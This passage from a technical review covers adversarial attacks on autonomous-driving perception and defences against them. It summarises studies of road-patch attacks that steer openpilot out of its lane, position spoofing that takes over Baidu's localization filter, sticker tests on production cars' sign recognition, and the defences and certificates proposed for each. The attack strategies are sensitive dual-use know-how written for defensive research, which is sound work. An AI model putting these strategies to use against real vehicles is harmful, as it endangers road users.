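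Systems with many rules have a different problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, combine a main classifier with detectors for individual attributes, much as KEMLP does, and join them in a Markov logic network. This assigns a probability to every combination of true and false statements $t_1, \dots, t_L$, such as "this is a stop sign" and "this is an octagon":

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_L) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\, f(t_1, \dots, t_L)\Big)$$

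Each rule $f$ equals 1 if the combination satisfies it and 0 if not, $w_f$ is its weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A detector that reports a probability $z$ gets the weight $\log\frac{z}{1-z}$, so without rules the system would repeat the detectors' probabilities. With rules, an attacker who changes "stop sign" to "speed limit" also has to make the outputs of the shape and content detectors consistent with that change.

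Calculating $Z$ exactly requires going through every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added statement. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another neural network to approximate the result in time proportional to the number of rules. They then applied randomized smoothing to the complete system, including all the detectors and rules. The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows every detector and rule, whereas the KEMLP experiments did not include such an attacker. But it covers only the label, so it does not limit how far an attack can shift the probability behind that label.

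The gains varied widely by task. Certified accuracy on pictures of animals rose from 36.0% for the best earlier method to 61.8% at a radius of 2.0. For words from a known list, it rose from 24.8% to 73.6% at a radius of 0.5, and for German traffic signs, from 83.3% to 84.4% at a radius of 0.4. Rules may help more with words because each letter occupies its own part of the picture, and a few legible letters can determine the rest. A sign's shape and content provide a less independent check because the main classifier already uses both.

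The radius is a bigger limitation for road signs than the small gain. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white changes the image by more than four times the certified radius. The certificates therefore cover faint changes across the whole sign, but not the stickers against which KEMLP had its best results.

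## Lane-keeping experiments with false markings and spoofed positions

Because a lane detector outputs a curve and not a label, small errors are normal and mostly harmless. What matters is how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, measure this as the largest sideways distance over a period $T$:

$$\text{drift} = \max_{t \le T} |L_t - C_t|$$

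$L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$, and $C_t$ is the centre of the lane. Drift depends on the steering as well as on the picture, and it builds up over many frames, so a proof about the label of a single picture has no direct equivalent for lane-keeping.

### Stickers in front of a Tesla, stains in front of openpilot

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Lab put white stickers on a road, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) mention "just three small stickers" in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, and Sato and colleagues put the length of the false line at under 5 metres. The road had no lane lines, so the test fell outside the conditions that lane centring is designed for.

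Sato and colleagues tested how well false lines work on roads with real markings. They used a computer to try every straight white line that fitted into a strip of the lane and kept the most damaging one. The line pushed the car out of its lane in 2.5% of scenarios with a 12-metre strip and in 54% with a 36-metre strip. A few short stickers are therefore probably a minor threat on a well-marked road. The researchers' own attack, a road patch patterned to look like dirt, succeeded in 66% of scenarios at 12 metres and in all of them at 36 metres.

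The researchers tested the patch on openpilot's lane detector, using 40 ten-second clips of human driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They used each clip for two attacks, one to the left and one to the right. Software added the patch to the recorded video and shifted the view as the simulated car drifted. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances take the car to the edge of its lane, and 2.5 seconds is the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard.

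The faintest of three patterns succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios and the other two in all of them, after about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver who began to react as soon as the attack took effect would typically be 1.6 seconds too late, although some drivers react faster than average and a car at the edge of its lane has not yet hit anything. In a study with 100 participants, fewer than 15% chose to take over driving when they saw either of the two fainter patterns 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded.

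The physical evidence comes from three separate tests, none of which drove a real car over a real patch. On a printed 1:12 model road, openpilot's camera device issued a 24.5° steering command, close to the 23.4° that the attack was designed to produce, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. In the third test, the researchers fed the false lane output directly into the software while a real Toyota Camry drove at about 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it.

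The Camry's other safety functions offered little protection. Its automatic emergency brake never engaged, and the collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering, so the same error affected both.

Sato and colleagues also tried five ways of cleaning up the image before detection, including blurring and JPEG compression. At settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They did not test adversarial training. All the results are for openpilot, mainly its lane detector from December 2019. Patterns designed for one version of the detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, so success against another maker's system is far from certain.

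### Accuracy scores and the path of the car

Developers usually judge lane detectors by a score from a 2017 competition, the share of points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the true line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that a car can stay centred despite larger errors if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. A detector that places both lines 25 pixels too far out scores zero, even though the middle of the lane hasn't moved. If it places both lines 15 pixels too far left, it gets a perfect score and the car steers off centre. The score also weights distant and near points equally, although near points matter more for steering.

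Sato and Chen compared this score with drift for four types of detector. They used 100 one-second scenarios from real drives, simulated the steering with openpilot's controller, and adapted the dirty-road attack to each detector.

| Detector type | Accuracy, no attack | Drift, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Drift, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every pixel | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
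| Picks one point per image row | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| Fits a curve directly | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| Adjusts straight guide lines | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, drift was nearly the same with all four detectors, even though their accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points. Under attack, drift was smallest with the curve-fitting detector, which ranked third in accuracy. Among the other three, higher accuracy went with less drift. Choosing the most accurate detector, which labels every pixel, would have meant about 10 cm more drift under attack than choosing the curve-fitting one.

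Sato and Chen also calculated the correlation between accuracy and drift across scenarios. Without an attack, it was between −0.57 and −0.65 for each detector. Because larger drift is worse, this means that higher accuracy went with better driving, which suggests that the usual score is a fair guide in ordinary conditions. Sato and Chen instead conclude that higher scores may have made driving worse. Their criticism of the score has more support under attack, where the correlation was between −0.27 and 0.08 and accuracy was a very weak guide to how far the car would drift.

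They propose a less compute-intensive substitute for a full simulation. It takes the detector's output for one frame, assumes perfect lane detection afterwards, and calculates how far the car would stray. Under attack, this estimate's correlation with the drift in the full simulation was at least 0.93 for every detector. Developers could use it while training a network, so that the training goal would better reflect how the car drives.

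### How a driverless car combines its position sensors

Unlike driver-assistance systems, driverless taxis steer mainly by their position on a detailed map. They estimate this position from several sensors at once. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found that 14 of 18 recent papers on this kind of localization at leading robotics conferences used a form of Kalman filter. Localization is therefore a good test of belief-based methods, because the filter calculates a posterior for the car's position and the car acts on it.

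The filter stores an estimate $x$ and a variance $P$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. In the system that Shen and colleagues studied, from the Chinese company Baidu, motion sensors report acceleration and rotation 200 times a second. The filter uses them to predict where the car has moved, and its uncertainty grows with each prediction. Satellite positions arrive once a second. Positions from lidar, a laser scanner whose readings the software matches to a stored map, arrive five times a second. For the sideways position alone, a new reading $z$ with variance $R$ changes the estimate as follows:

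$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P$$

The weight $K$ is close to 1 if the filter is unsure and the sensor claims to be precise, and close to 0 in the opposite case. Before using a reading, the filter checks whether it is plausible, and typically discards or discounts it if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841$$

which means that the reading differs from the estimate by more than 1.96 standard deviations.

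If all errors are independent and normally distributed, and each sensor reports its own variance correctly, the update gives the exact posterior. But the formulas include no prior probability of an attack, so they treat a forged satellite position as a genuine reading with some noise. They also treat the errors of successive readings as independent, although a single attacker may have caused them all.

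### How a false position takes over

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what this omission can do. Suppose the filter's estimate is correct with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a forged satellite position is reported with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The filter then gives the forged position a weight of 0.2 and accepts readings up to about 22 cm from its estimate. The worst forged reading shifts the estimate by about 4 cm, and the next lidar readings move it back.

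If the filter's standard deviation is 30 cm, perhaps because the lidar has matched its map poorly for a while, the weight rises to 0.9 and the filter accepts readings up to 62 cm away. One forged reading can then shift the estimate by 56 cm. The filter's standard deviation also falls to about 9 cm, even though the estimate is now wrong. If a correct lidar reading with a standard deviation of 10 cm arrives next, it lies about 4 standard deviations from the estimate, and the filter rejects it.

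Shen and colleagues found this effect in Baidu's filter and call it take-over. They searched for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second window of a four-minute recorded drive. In 76% of the windows, the estimate moved less than the 0.895 metres needed to put a car off a local road. In 14%, the error grew exponentially to more than 2 metres, and the filter ended up rejecting the lidar readings as outliers. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the estimate moved no more than 8 cm in any window. Take-over was much more likely when the filter or the lidar was already reporting high uncertainty.

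The researchers then built an attack that waits for such a moment. It assumes that the attacker follows the car and tracks its position closely. If the car's estimated position is wrongly too far right, the car steers left to correct it and drifts left on the road. On six recorded drives, with two minutes for each attempt, at least 97% of attempts shifted the estimate far enough to put the car off the road, and at least 91% shifted it far enough to put the car in the oncoming lane.

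Those figures use the best attack settings for each drive, chosen with hindsight. With settings chosen on other drives, the average success rates were 84% and 81%. On the one drive where the researchers tried random false positions against Baidu's filter, under 4% of attempts succeeded, so combining sensors protects against a crude attacker.

The researchers did not spoof a moving car, for legal and cost reasons. When they added the steering response to one recorded drive, the attack still put the car off the road in 97% of attempts. They could obtain only one production-grade filter, Baidu's, and other companies' filters may differ. Even so, the study found a serious weakness in a belief-based system that was accurate to about 5 cm in normal use. The filter handled noise well, but its model did not account for an attacker.

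### Lane lines as a second opinion

Shen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the camera's lane lines could expose a false position, because a car that leaves its lane can detect this without knowing where it is on the map. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, turned the idea into a working defence called LD³. It calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and the map ($D^{\text{fused}}$) and once from the camera's lane lines ($D^{\text{lane}}$). It then keeps a running total of the disagreement:

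$$S_i = \max\big(0,\; S_{i-1} + |D_i^{\text{fused}} - D_i^{\text{lane}}| - b\big)$$

In ordinary driving the two distances differed by less than 0.6 metres, so setting the allowance $b$ to 0.6 metres keeps the total at zero. The system raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1 metres.

In tests on four recorded drives, including one with snow on the road, LD³ detected all 562 attacks before the car reached the lane line and raised no false alarms. An alternative that predicted the car's motion from its controls did little better than guessing.

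The perfect score may be too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same four drives that produced it. They also had to calculate what the camera would have reported during an attack, because it had recorded undisturbed driving. A separate night drive again produced no errors, across 98 attacked and 98 normal stretches of road. If the stretches are independent, zero false alarms in the 98 normal ones is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. That rate would be far too high for a taxi fleet, because every alarm stops the car.

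After an alarm, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and steers to stay in its lane until it stops, which takes about 7 seconds at highway speed. When it braked but kept steering by the fused position, over 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still succeeded, even though LD³ had detected them all. The full defence therefore combines both sources in a small Kalman filter and gives less weight to whichever has recently placed the car farther from the lane centre. In four highway cases the car briefly crossed the line, but it always stopped inside its lane.

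This weighting rule doesn't account for which source is more likely to be right. It could favour the wrong one if the steering has already cancelled the false offset, because the fused position then puts the car in the middle of the lane while the camera correctly shows a drift. Tests with steering in the loop are therefore more informative than recorded drives. In four simulated scenarios with ten runs each, the largest drift averaged between 0.43 and 0.69 metres with the defence, and the car always stopped in its lane. Without the defence, it averaged between 0.97 and 7.94 metres, and the car left the road or hit something.

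A driverless test vehicle in a car park gave similar results at 9 mph. It drifted 0.36 metres with the defence. Without it, the vehicle drifted 2.59 metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. The vehicle's software could not convert detected lane lines into distances, so the researchers supplied the correct lane position from the map. The test therefore shows that the car can respond to a reliable second source of lane position, but not that its camera would provide one.

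LD³ also needs lane markings, so it switches off at junctions. Shen and colleagues found that only 0.8% of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch without markings. The attacker cannot predict when the filter will be vulnerable, and so can hardly choose where the attack succeeds. It is easier to make the car stop. A dirty-road pattern that disrupts the lane detector makes it disagree with the position estimate, and the car then stops in the traffic lane even though that estimate was correct.

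### Limits on drift, and the missing certificate

An adaptive attacker would keep the disagreement just below the alarm level. Shen and colleagues calculated how far such an attacker could push the car in one step, starting from a running total of zero. If the lane detector is exact, the attacker could push the car $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$ metres, about enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker can also exploit the detector's own errors, the largest drift on any of the four drives rises to 0.99 metres for an average error and 1.29 metres for a rare, very large one.

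They count this as a success because the attack's goal on local roads was 1.3 metres. The remaining margin is 1 centimetre and depends on the lane width. On an urban lane 2.7 metres wide, a car can cross the line by drifting less than half a metre, which LD³ would not reliably detect in time.

The calculation resembles a worst-case guarantee because it covers every false position the attacker might send. However, its limits on the lane detector's errors come from measurements on ordinary drives, and it assumes that nobody attacks the position and the lane detector at once. Shen and colleagues consider such a double attack difficult, but a certificate's threat model would have to include it or explicitly exclude it.

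A certificate for lane position would state a maximum drift $B$ that holds for every attack $a$ in a threat model $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\max_{t \le T} |L_t(a) - C_t| \le B \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A}$$

None of these lane and localization studies proves such a statement. The methods that work for signs are not easy to apply to these tasks. PatchCleanser needs a mask that hides the whole patch, but the dirty-road patches were 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long in the main tests, so the mask would also hide the lane lines. Yan and Yin list lane recognition among the tasks that attacks threaten, but the smoothing guarantee they describe applies to class labels.

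A proof could have two steps. The first would show that no permitted attack can move the detected lane centre by more than a set distance, say 20 cm, in a single frame. The second would show that if the steering controller's target is never more than 20 cm off, the controller keeps the car within a slightly larger distance of the true centre. The second step is a familiar type of problem in control engineering. The first is harder because it has to hold for every view the car might have once the attack has begun to move it.

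## Simulated drives that measure the cost in braking and distance

In lane-keeping, a recognition error shows up as sideways drift. At a stop sign, it shows up as lost stopping distance. A car with speed $v$ and reaction time $\rho$ that brakes at a constant rate $b$ stops within

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a car needs about 31 metres to stop with firm braking at 4 m/s² and 19 metres with emergency braking at 8 m/s². A car that is still unsure about a sign 31 metres away can drive another 12 metres and still stop in time. That takes about 0.87 seconds, enough for 26 more frames at 30 frames a second, but the car then has to brake twice as hard if there is a sign. If it decides to brake 0.3 seconds after the last point at which an emergency stop would work, it crosses the stop line at about 29 km/h.

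The extra frames help more against a branch in front of the sign than against stickers that work from every distance. A slow defence can also use up the available time, because the car would travel 9 of the 12 metres during the 672 milliseconds PatchCleanser takes to process one picture.

This reserve shrinks on a slippery road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. The dry values allow braking at 6.9 to 7.8 m/s², so 8 m/s² is slightly optimistic even in good weather. At a coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s², and the car has to decide at least 31 metres away.

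### Altered stop signs in fog and glare

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how late detectors can recognise a stop sign. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car approached the sign at a constant 30 mph while five standard detectors looked for it. The researchers averaged the detectors' probabilities and required the average to reach at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, their stopping distance on a dry road. They ran 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, then 1,056 harsher ones. The table shows some of the failures they describe.

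| Scene | Average probability at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly in front of the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun straight ahead | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog, tree partly in front of the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |

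The simulated car never braked, so its speed at the sign has to be calculated. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7.2 m/s², the car passes the sign at about 20 mph if it recognises it at 13.5 metres, and at about 28 mph if it recognises it at 8 metres. The braking rate comes from the study's formula, and the researchers describe it as a comfortable stop, although it uses nearly all the grip of a dry road. With their reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², the car would need 36 metres to stop, so their pass mark is lenient.

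Fog had a much larger effect than glare at the stopping distance. But the glare scene is a weak test of glare because it sets the sun 10° below the horizon, a position used for night elsewhere in the paper. The paper also describes selected failures without giving the share of scenes that failed.

On a clear day, a belief-based policy might have worked better against the altered sign. The average probability was about 0.65 at 40 metres and about 0.15 at its lowest, far above the 0.01 at which the car in the earlier junction example brakes. But this comparison treats the average as a posterior, which nobody has shown it to be. Every scene contained a stop sign, so the study doesn't measure how often the same detectors would give 0.15 on a road without one. The averaging also sets any detector's score below 0.20 to zero, which discards weak evidence that a belief-based policy would use.

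The researchers treated disagreement between the detectors as uncertainty, but this method failed in one of their two tests with a real vehicle. In that test, a person stood partly in front of the sign as the car approached at 25 mph. All five detectors agreed that there was no sign until the car was less than 19 metres away, too close to stop in time. They had all been trained on the same photographs, so it is not surprising that they made the same mistake. In the other test, at 10 mph, the detectors' average fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign and then recovered. A car that remembers detected signs, as production cars commonly do, could ignore such a drop.

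### A worst-case rule for following distance

Engineers already use worst-case reasoning to set the distance between cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules under which a car should never cause an accident. The rules assume limits on what other drivers do, a kind of assumption that the standard IEEE 2846 also covers. For two cars in one lane, RSS supposes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car may accelerate throughout its reaction time and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes out the required gap, which is zero if the expression is negative:

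$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $b_{\min}$ is its guaranteed braking, and $b_{\max}$ is the front car's hardest braking. Suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². The gap is then

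$$6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 - 12.1 \approx 23 \text{ metres}$$

If the front car could brake at no more than 4 m/s², 11 metres would be enough. Allowing for its emergency stop therefore requires 12 more metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof that cars following these rules keep enough distance to stop, but the proof holds only within the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) illustrates the limits with a collision caused by a comet, for which the car is not held responsible. The paper also notes that the required responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

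### What perception errors do to the guarantee

The formula assumes the speeds and the gap are known. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say their rules concern decisions made by hardware and software that work without error. They handle sensing errors separately, with at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. Their target is one fatality in a billion hours of driving. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could support this, whereas demonstrating it directly would take at least a billion hours.

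The saving depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If each fails dangerously once in about 30,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If just 1 failure in 1,000 has a cause common to both, the joint rate is about 30 times too high. An attacker who reliably fools one subsystem leaves the car with only the other. Radar can't read the face of a sign, so for signs the other source would have to be something like a map.

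*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that uses a learned model to estimate the front car's tyre grip. In the example above, if the true friction coefficient is 0.8 but the model reports 0.4, the rear car assumes that the front car can brake at no more than 3.9 m/s² and keeps a gap of 10 metres when it needs 23. Underestimating grip is the dangerous error here, unless the system also lowers its assumption about its own brakes.

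One remedy is to account for perception uncertainty when choosing an action. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS by Salay and co-authors in which the perception system's confidence is a lower bound on the probability that the chosen action is safe. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as that confidence. At 99.9% confidence and one such decision a minute, it would still permit an unsafe action about every 17 hours on average.

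*VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adds a margin to the RSS gap when visibility is poor:

$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1 - o)^{\alpha}$$

The score $o$ is 1 for a perfect view ahead, and $d_0$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are settings. With the invented values $d_0 = 2$ metres, $\tau = 0.5$ seconds and $\alpha = 1$, a car at 50 km/h with a visibility score of 0.5 keeps an extra 4.5 metres. The extra distance is sensible in fog, but an attack on a clear day can leave the score high and the extra distance close to zero.

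### A certificate that reaches the controller

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, connected a certified network to a steering controller. The network classifies the weather or road surface from a camera frame, and a table converts that label into a range of tyre grip. The controller picks the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable for every value in the range. Randomized smoothing protects the label, but the certificate rules out only errors that would make the car drive less cautiously, so the network may mistake a sunny road for a snowy one but not the reverse. As the friction example above shows, treating snow as the safer label suits steering but may not suit following distance.

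In another version, the network estimates grip directly, and the system takes the median of its estimates over many noisy copies of the picture. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can move the median no further than two percentiles of the estimates:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

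where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $\epsilon = \sigma$ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Guarding against a larger attack widens the range of possible grip and lowers the permitted speed, down to a standstill if necessary.

On CARLA frames, an attack on the label raised the researchers' measure of steering instability from 0 to 200, and smoothing cut it to 6.36. On two sets of real road pictures, smoothing cut it from 37.5 to 19.0 and from 61.5 to 6.8. The smoothing results are the best of three noise levels, chosen separately for each set. The version with direct estimates had no instability under attack on any of the three sets.

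Smoothing barely reduced speed. The direct-estimate version reached 16.8 on CARLA frames (the tables give no unit), both with smoothing under attack and with neither. The label-based system reached 29.4, so the direct-estimate version, which was the most stable, was also much slower. For attacks meant to slow the car down, the fall is from about 28 to 13 in the text, but the figure in the table is 27.4, so the benefit of defending against them is unclear. The experiment used stored frames, which didn't change with the car's steering or speed, and included no other traffic that the car could hit.

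### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated full drives, though with a small robot among pedestrians. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how much future reward $Q(s,a)$ to expect from action $a$ in situation $s$. Their robot received a reading $\tilde{s}$ of a pedestrian's position that might be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, and chose

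$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \min_{s \in B_\epsilon(\tilde{s})} Q(s,a)$$

where $B_\epsilon(\tilde{s})$ contains every situation compatible with the reading. They replaced the exact minimum, which takes too long to compute, with a guaranteed lower bound. The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of future reward, so it is of little use if the network misjudges the situation.

Collisions fell as the robot allowed for larger errors, set by $\epsilon$. The reward rose until $\epsilon$ was about 0.1 and dropped sharply above about 0.2. At 2.0 the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even though its readings in that test were correct. The best $\epsilon$ was close to the size of the actual attack, which a designer would have to guess.

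Each decision took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary network. A car at 50 km/h would travel only 2 centimetres further in the extra time, but this network had just two layers of 64 units and received positions instead of pictures. The robot moved at a constant 1 m/s and could only change direction, so the experiment could not test braking. The attacks used a single-step approximation to the worst case, and stronger ones might have caused more collisions.

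### Beliefs and worst cases together

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the same cautious choice but narrow down the situations it has to cover. An object can't jump across the road between two frames, so many readings are incompatible with what came before. Their program keeps a set $M_t$ of possible true situations and updates it by

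$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in M_t\} \cap B_\epsilon(\tilde{s}_{t+1})$$

This belief is a list of possibilities that, unlike a posterior, has no probabilities attached. For larger problems, a network that tracks many weighted guesses replaces this list.

They tested the method in a simple game in which a player looks for gold and avoids a bomb. The ordinary program averaged a reward of 156.5 without an attack and −53 under a strong one. Under the same attack, the worst-case choice alone averaged −71, the belief alone 45.7, and both together 176. The combination seems much better than either part, but each average comes from ten games, and the scores for the belief alone had a standard deviation of 134. The comparison also put each part at a disadvantage, because the worst-case version used a program trained with beliefs but ran it without them, while the belief-only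 version used a program trained without beliefs.

In the video game Pong, nearly all the protection came from the belief, which a model produced by cleaning up the picture. This model scored 18.8 alone and 19.3 with the worst-case choice, while the worst-case choice alone scored −21, the lowest possible result. In the game Freeway, the extra protection lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 28.8, or to 31.2 with a faster cleaning model.

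Sun and Zheng also prove a limit on the long-run loss from pessimism:

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards, and $\Delta$ grows in proportion to the size of the attack. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 19,900, so the limit is far too loose to set a safety margin. The work leaves open how a strong attacker might manipulate the belief, which would be the obvious adaptive attack.

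Later work is closer to driving but has not settled how belief-based and worst-case defences compare. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) examines how a driving program behaves when it has information on whether its perception is uncertain. It reports no known earlier study of that question. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) presents a method that gives the camera less weight as its uncertainty rises and ignores it above a set level.

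At the junction from the earlier examples, a car that ignored the camera would have only the map to rely on. The map prior of 5% is above the braking threshold of 1%, so the car would stop, and 19 of 20 such stops would be needless. The rule also does not protect against attacks that make a network give wrong answers with high confidence. Feng and colleagues showed that such attacks are easy on small pictures.

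### Comparing the costs

The studies measure different things, and none of them counts needless stops.

| Study | Collisions | Needless stops | Speed or progress lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No traffic; instability 200 → 6.36 on CARLA frames | Not counted | Almost none from smoothing | Not given |
| Everett and colleagues | Fewer with more caution | Robot can't stop | Never reaches the goal at the most cautious setting | 1.85 ms instead of 0.30 ms |
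| Sun and Zheng | Game scores only | Not counted | Freeway score 15% lower without an attack | Slow with the full picture-cleaning model |
| Vassilev and colleagues | None simulated | Every scene had a stop sign | Constant speed | Not given |

A car that needlessly brakes from 50 km/h to a stop at 4 m/s² and immediately accelerates back to 50 km/h at 2 m/s² loses roughly 5.2 seconds. Slowing to 30 km/h and speeding up again at the same rates loses roughly 0.8 seconds.

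### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A rear-end collision is a much more serious problem than lost time. If a car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² for a sign that isn't there, a driver following at 50 km/h who reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s² instead, 9 metres are enough. A driver who leaves a one-second gap, or 14 metres at this speed, would hit the car in the first case but not in the second.

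(The RSS formula would give 8.8 metres in the second case, because it assumes that the cars are closest once both have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) corrects for cases like this one, in which they are closest while still moving.)

Waiting for 26 more frames thus lowers the chance of a needless stop but transfers some of the risk to the car behind, because any stop that follows is a hard one. A stationary car can also block a junction or a railway crossing, which may be what an attacker wants. Drivers' complaints about false braking suggest that cars also brake needlessly without an attack.

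### Slowing down while in doubt

Slow driving is a compromise between stopping and driving on. A car that begins a 4 m/s² stop 31 metres before the line slows to 30 km/h with 8.7 metres left. By then it has collected almost two seconds of further frames. If it releases the brake there, it can still make an emergency stop within 8.5 metres, including the usual reaction time. If the sign turns out to be real, the car continues its gentle stop.

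The two approaches have separate jobs in such a fallback. The posterior determines when to slow down, and a worst-case calculation determines by how much. If the car can be sure of the road for only $d$ metres ahead, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance is

$$v = -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bd}$$

For $d = 13$ metres, braking at 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this gives about 30 km/h. Schott and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, called a safety shield, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. They caution that such methods suit uncertainties that engineers can measure and write rules for in advance. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' controller lowers the speed as its estimate of grip becomes less certain.

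Suppose the car can also slow down, and keep the earlier losses of 1 for a needless stop and 99 for running a stop sign. A needless slowdown has a loss of 0.16 because it takes 16% as much time as a full stop. Running a stop sign at 30 km/h has 36% of the loss at 50 km/h because the car has 36% of the kinetic energy. Slowing down is then the best action when the posterior probability of a stop sign is between about 0.25% and 2.3%. With a map prior of 5%, the car responds once the attack prior reaches about 3%, compared with 18% when it could only brake or drive on.

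These numbers suit a town street. On a motorway, a car that slows to 30 km/h because of a doubtful sign is itself a hazard, so the penalty for slowing down has to be higher. A belief-based trigger would rarely slow the car there, because the map prior for a stop sign is close to zero, whereas a rule that responds to every uncertain image would still slow it.

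## Tests on production cars and with physical signs

None of the simulated drives used sign-recognition software from a production car. Carmakers keep that software closed, so testers have to set up a sign, drive towards it and watch the dashboard. Wang and colleagues did this with four models from leading brands in the United States. They estimate that the systems in these models made up at least 33% of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. To protect the makers, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested.

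### Thirty combinations, two successes

Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks. They chose three published methods whose physical patterns had already worked on detectors other than the one used to design them. The methods came from the group behind the sticker experiment on stop signs, from Zhao and colleagues, and from a 2022 paper by Wei Jia and co-authors. Wang and colleagues generated patterns for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested them in bright afternoon sun. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and source detector three times, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

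Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 failed. Although that car came from a top brand, it was more vulnerable to borrowed patterns than academic detectors are. Wei Jia and co-authors had also reported success against a commercial system, but their result did not generally carry over to these cars.

With only three runs per combination, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63% for that combination. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make a high average rate very unlikely, at least for patterns not designed for the car being tested.

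### A stop sign that stays for a minute

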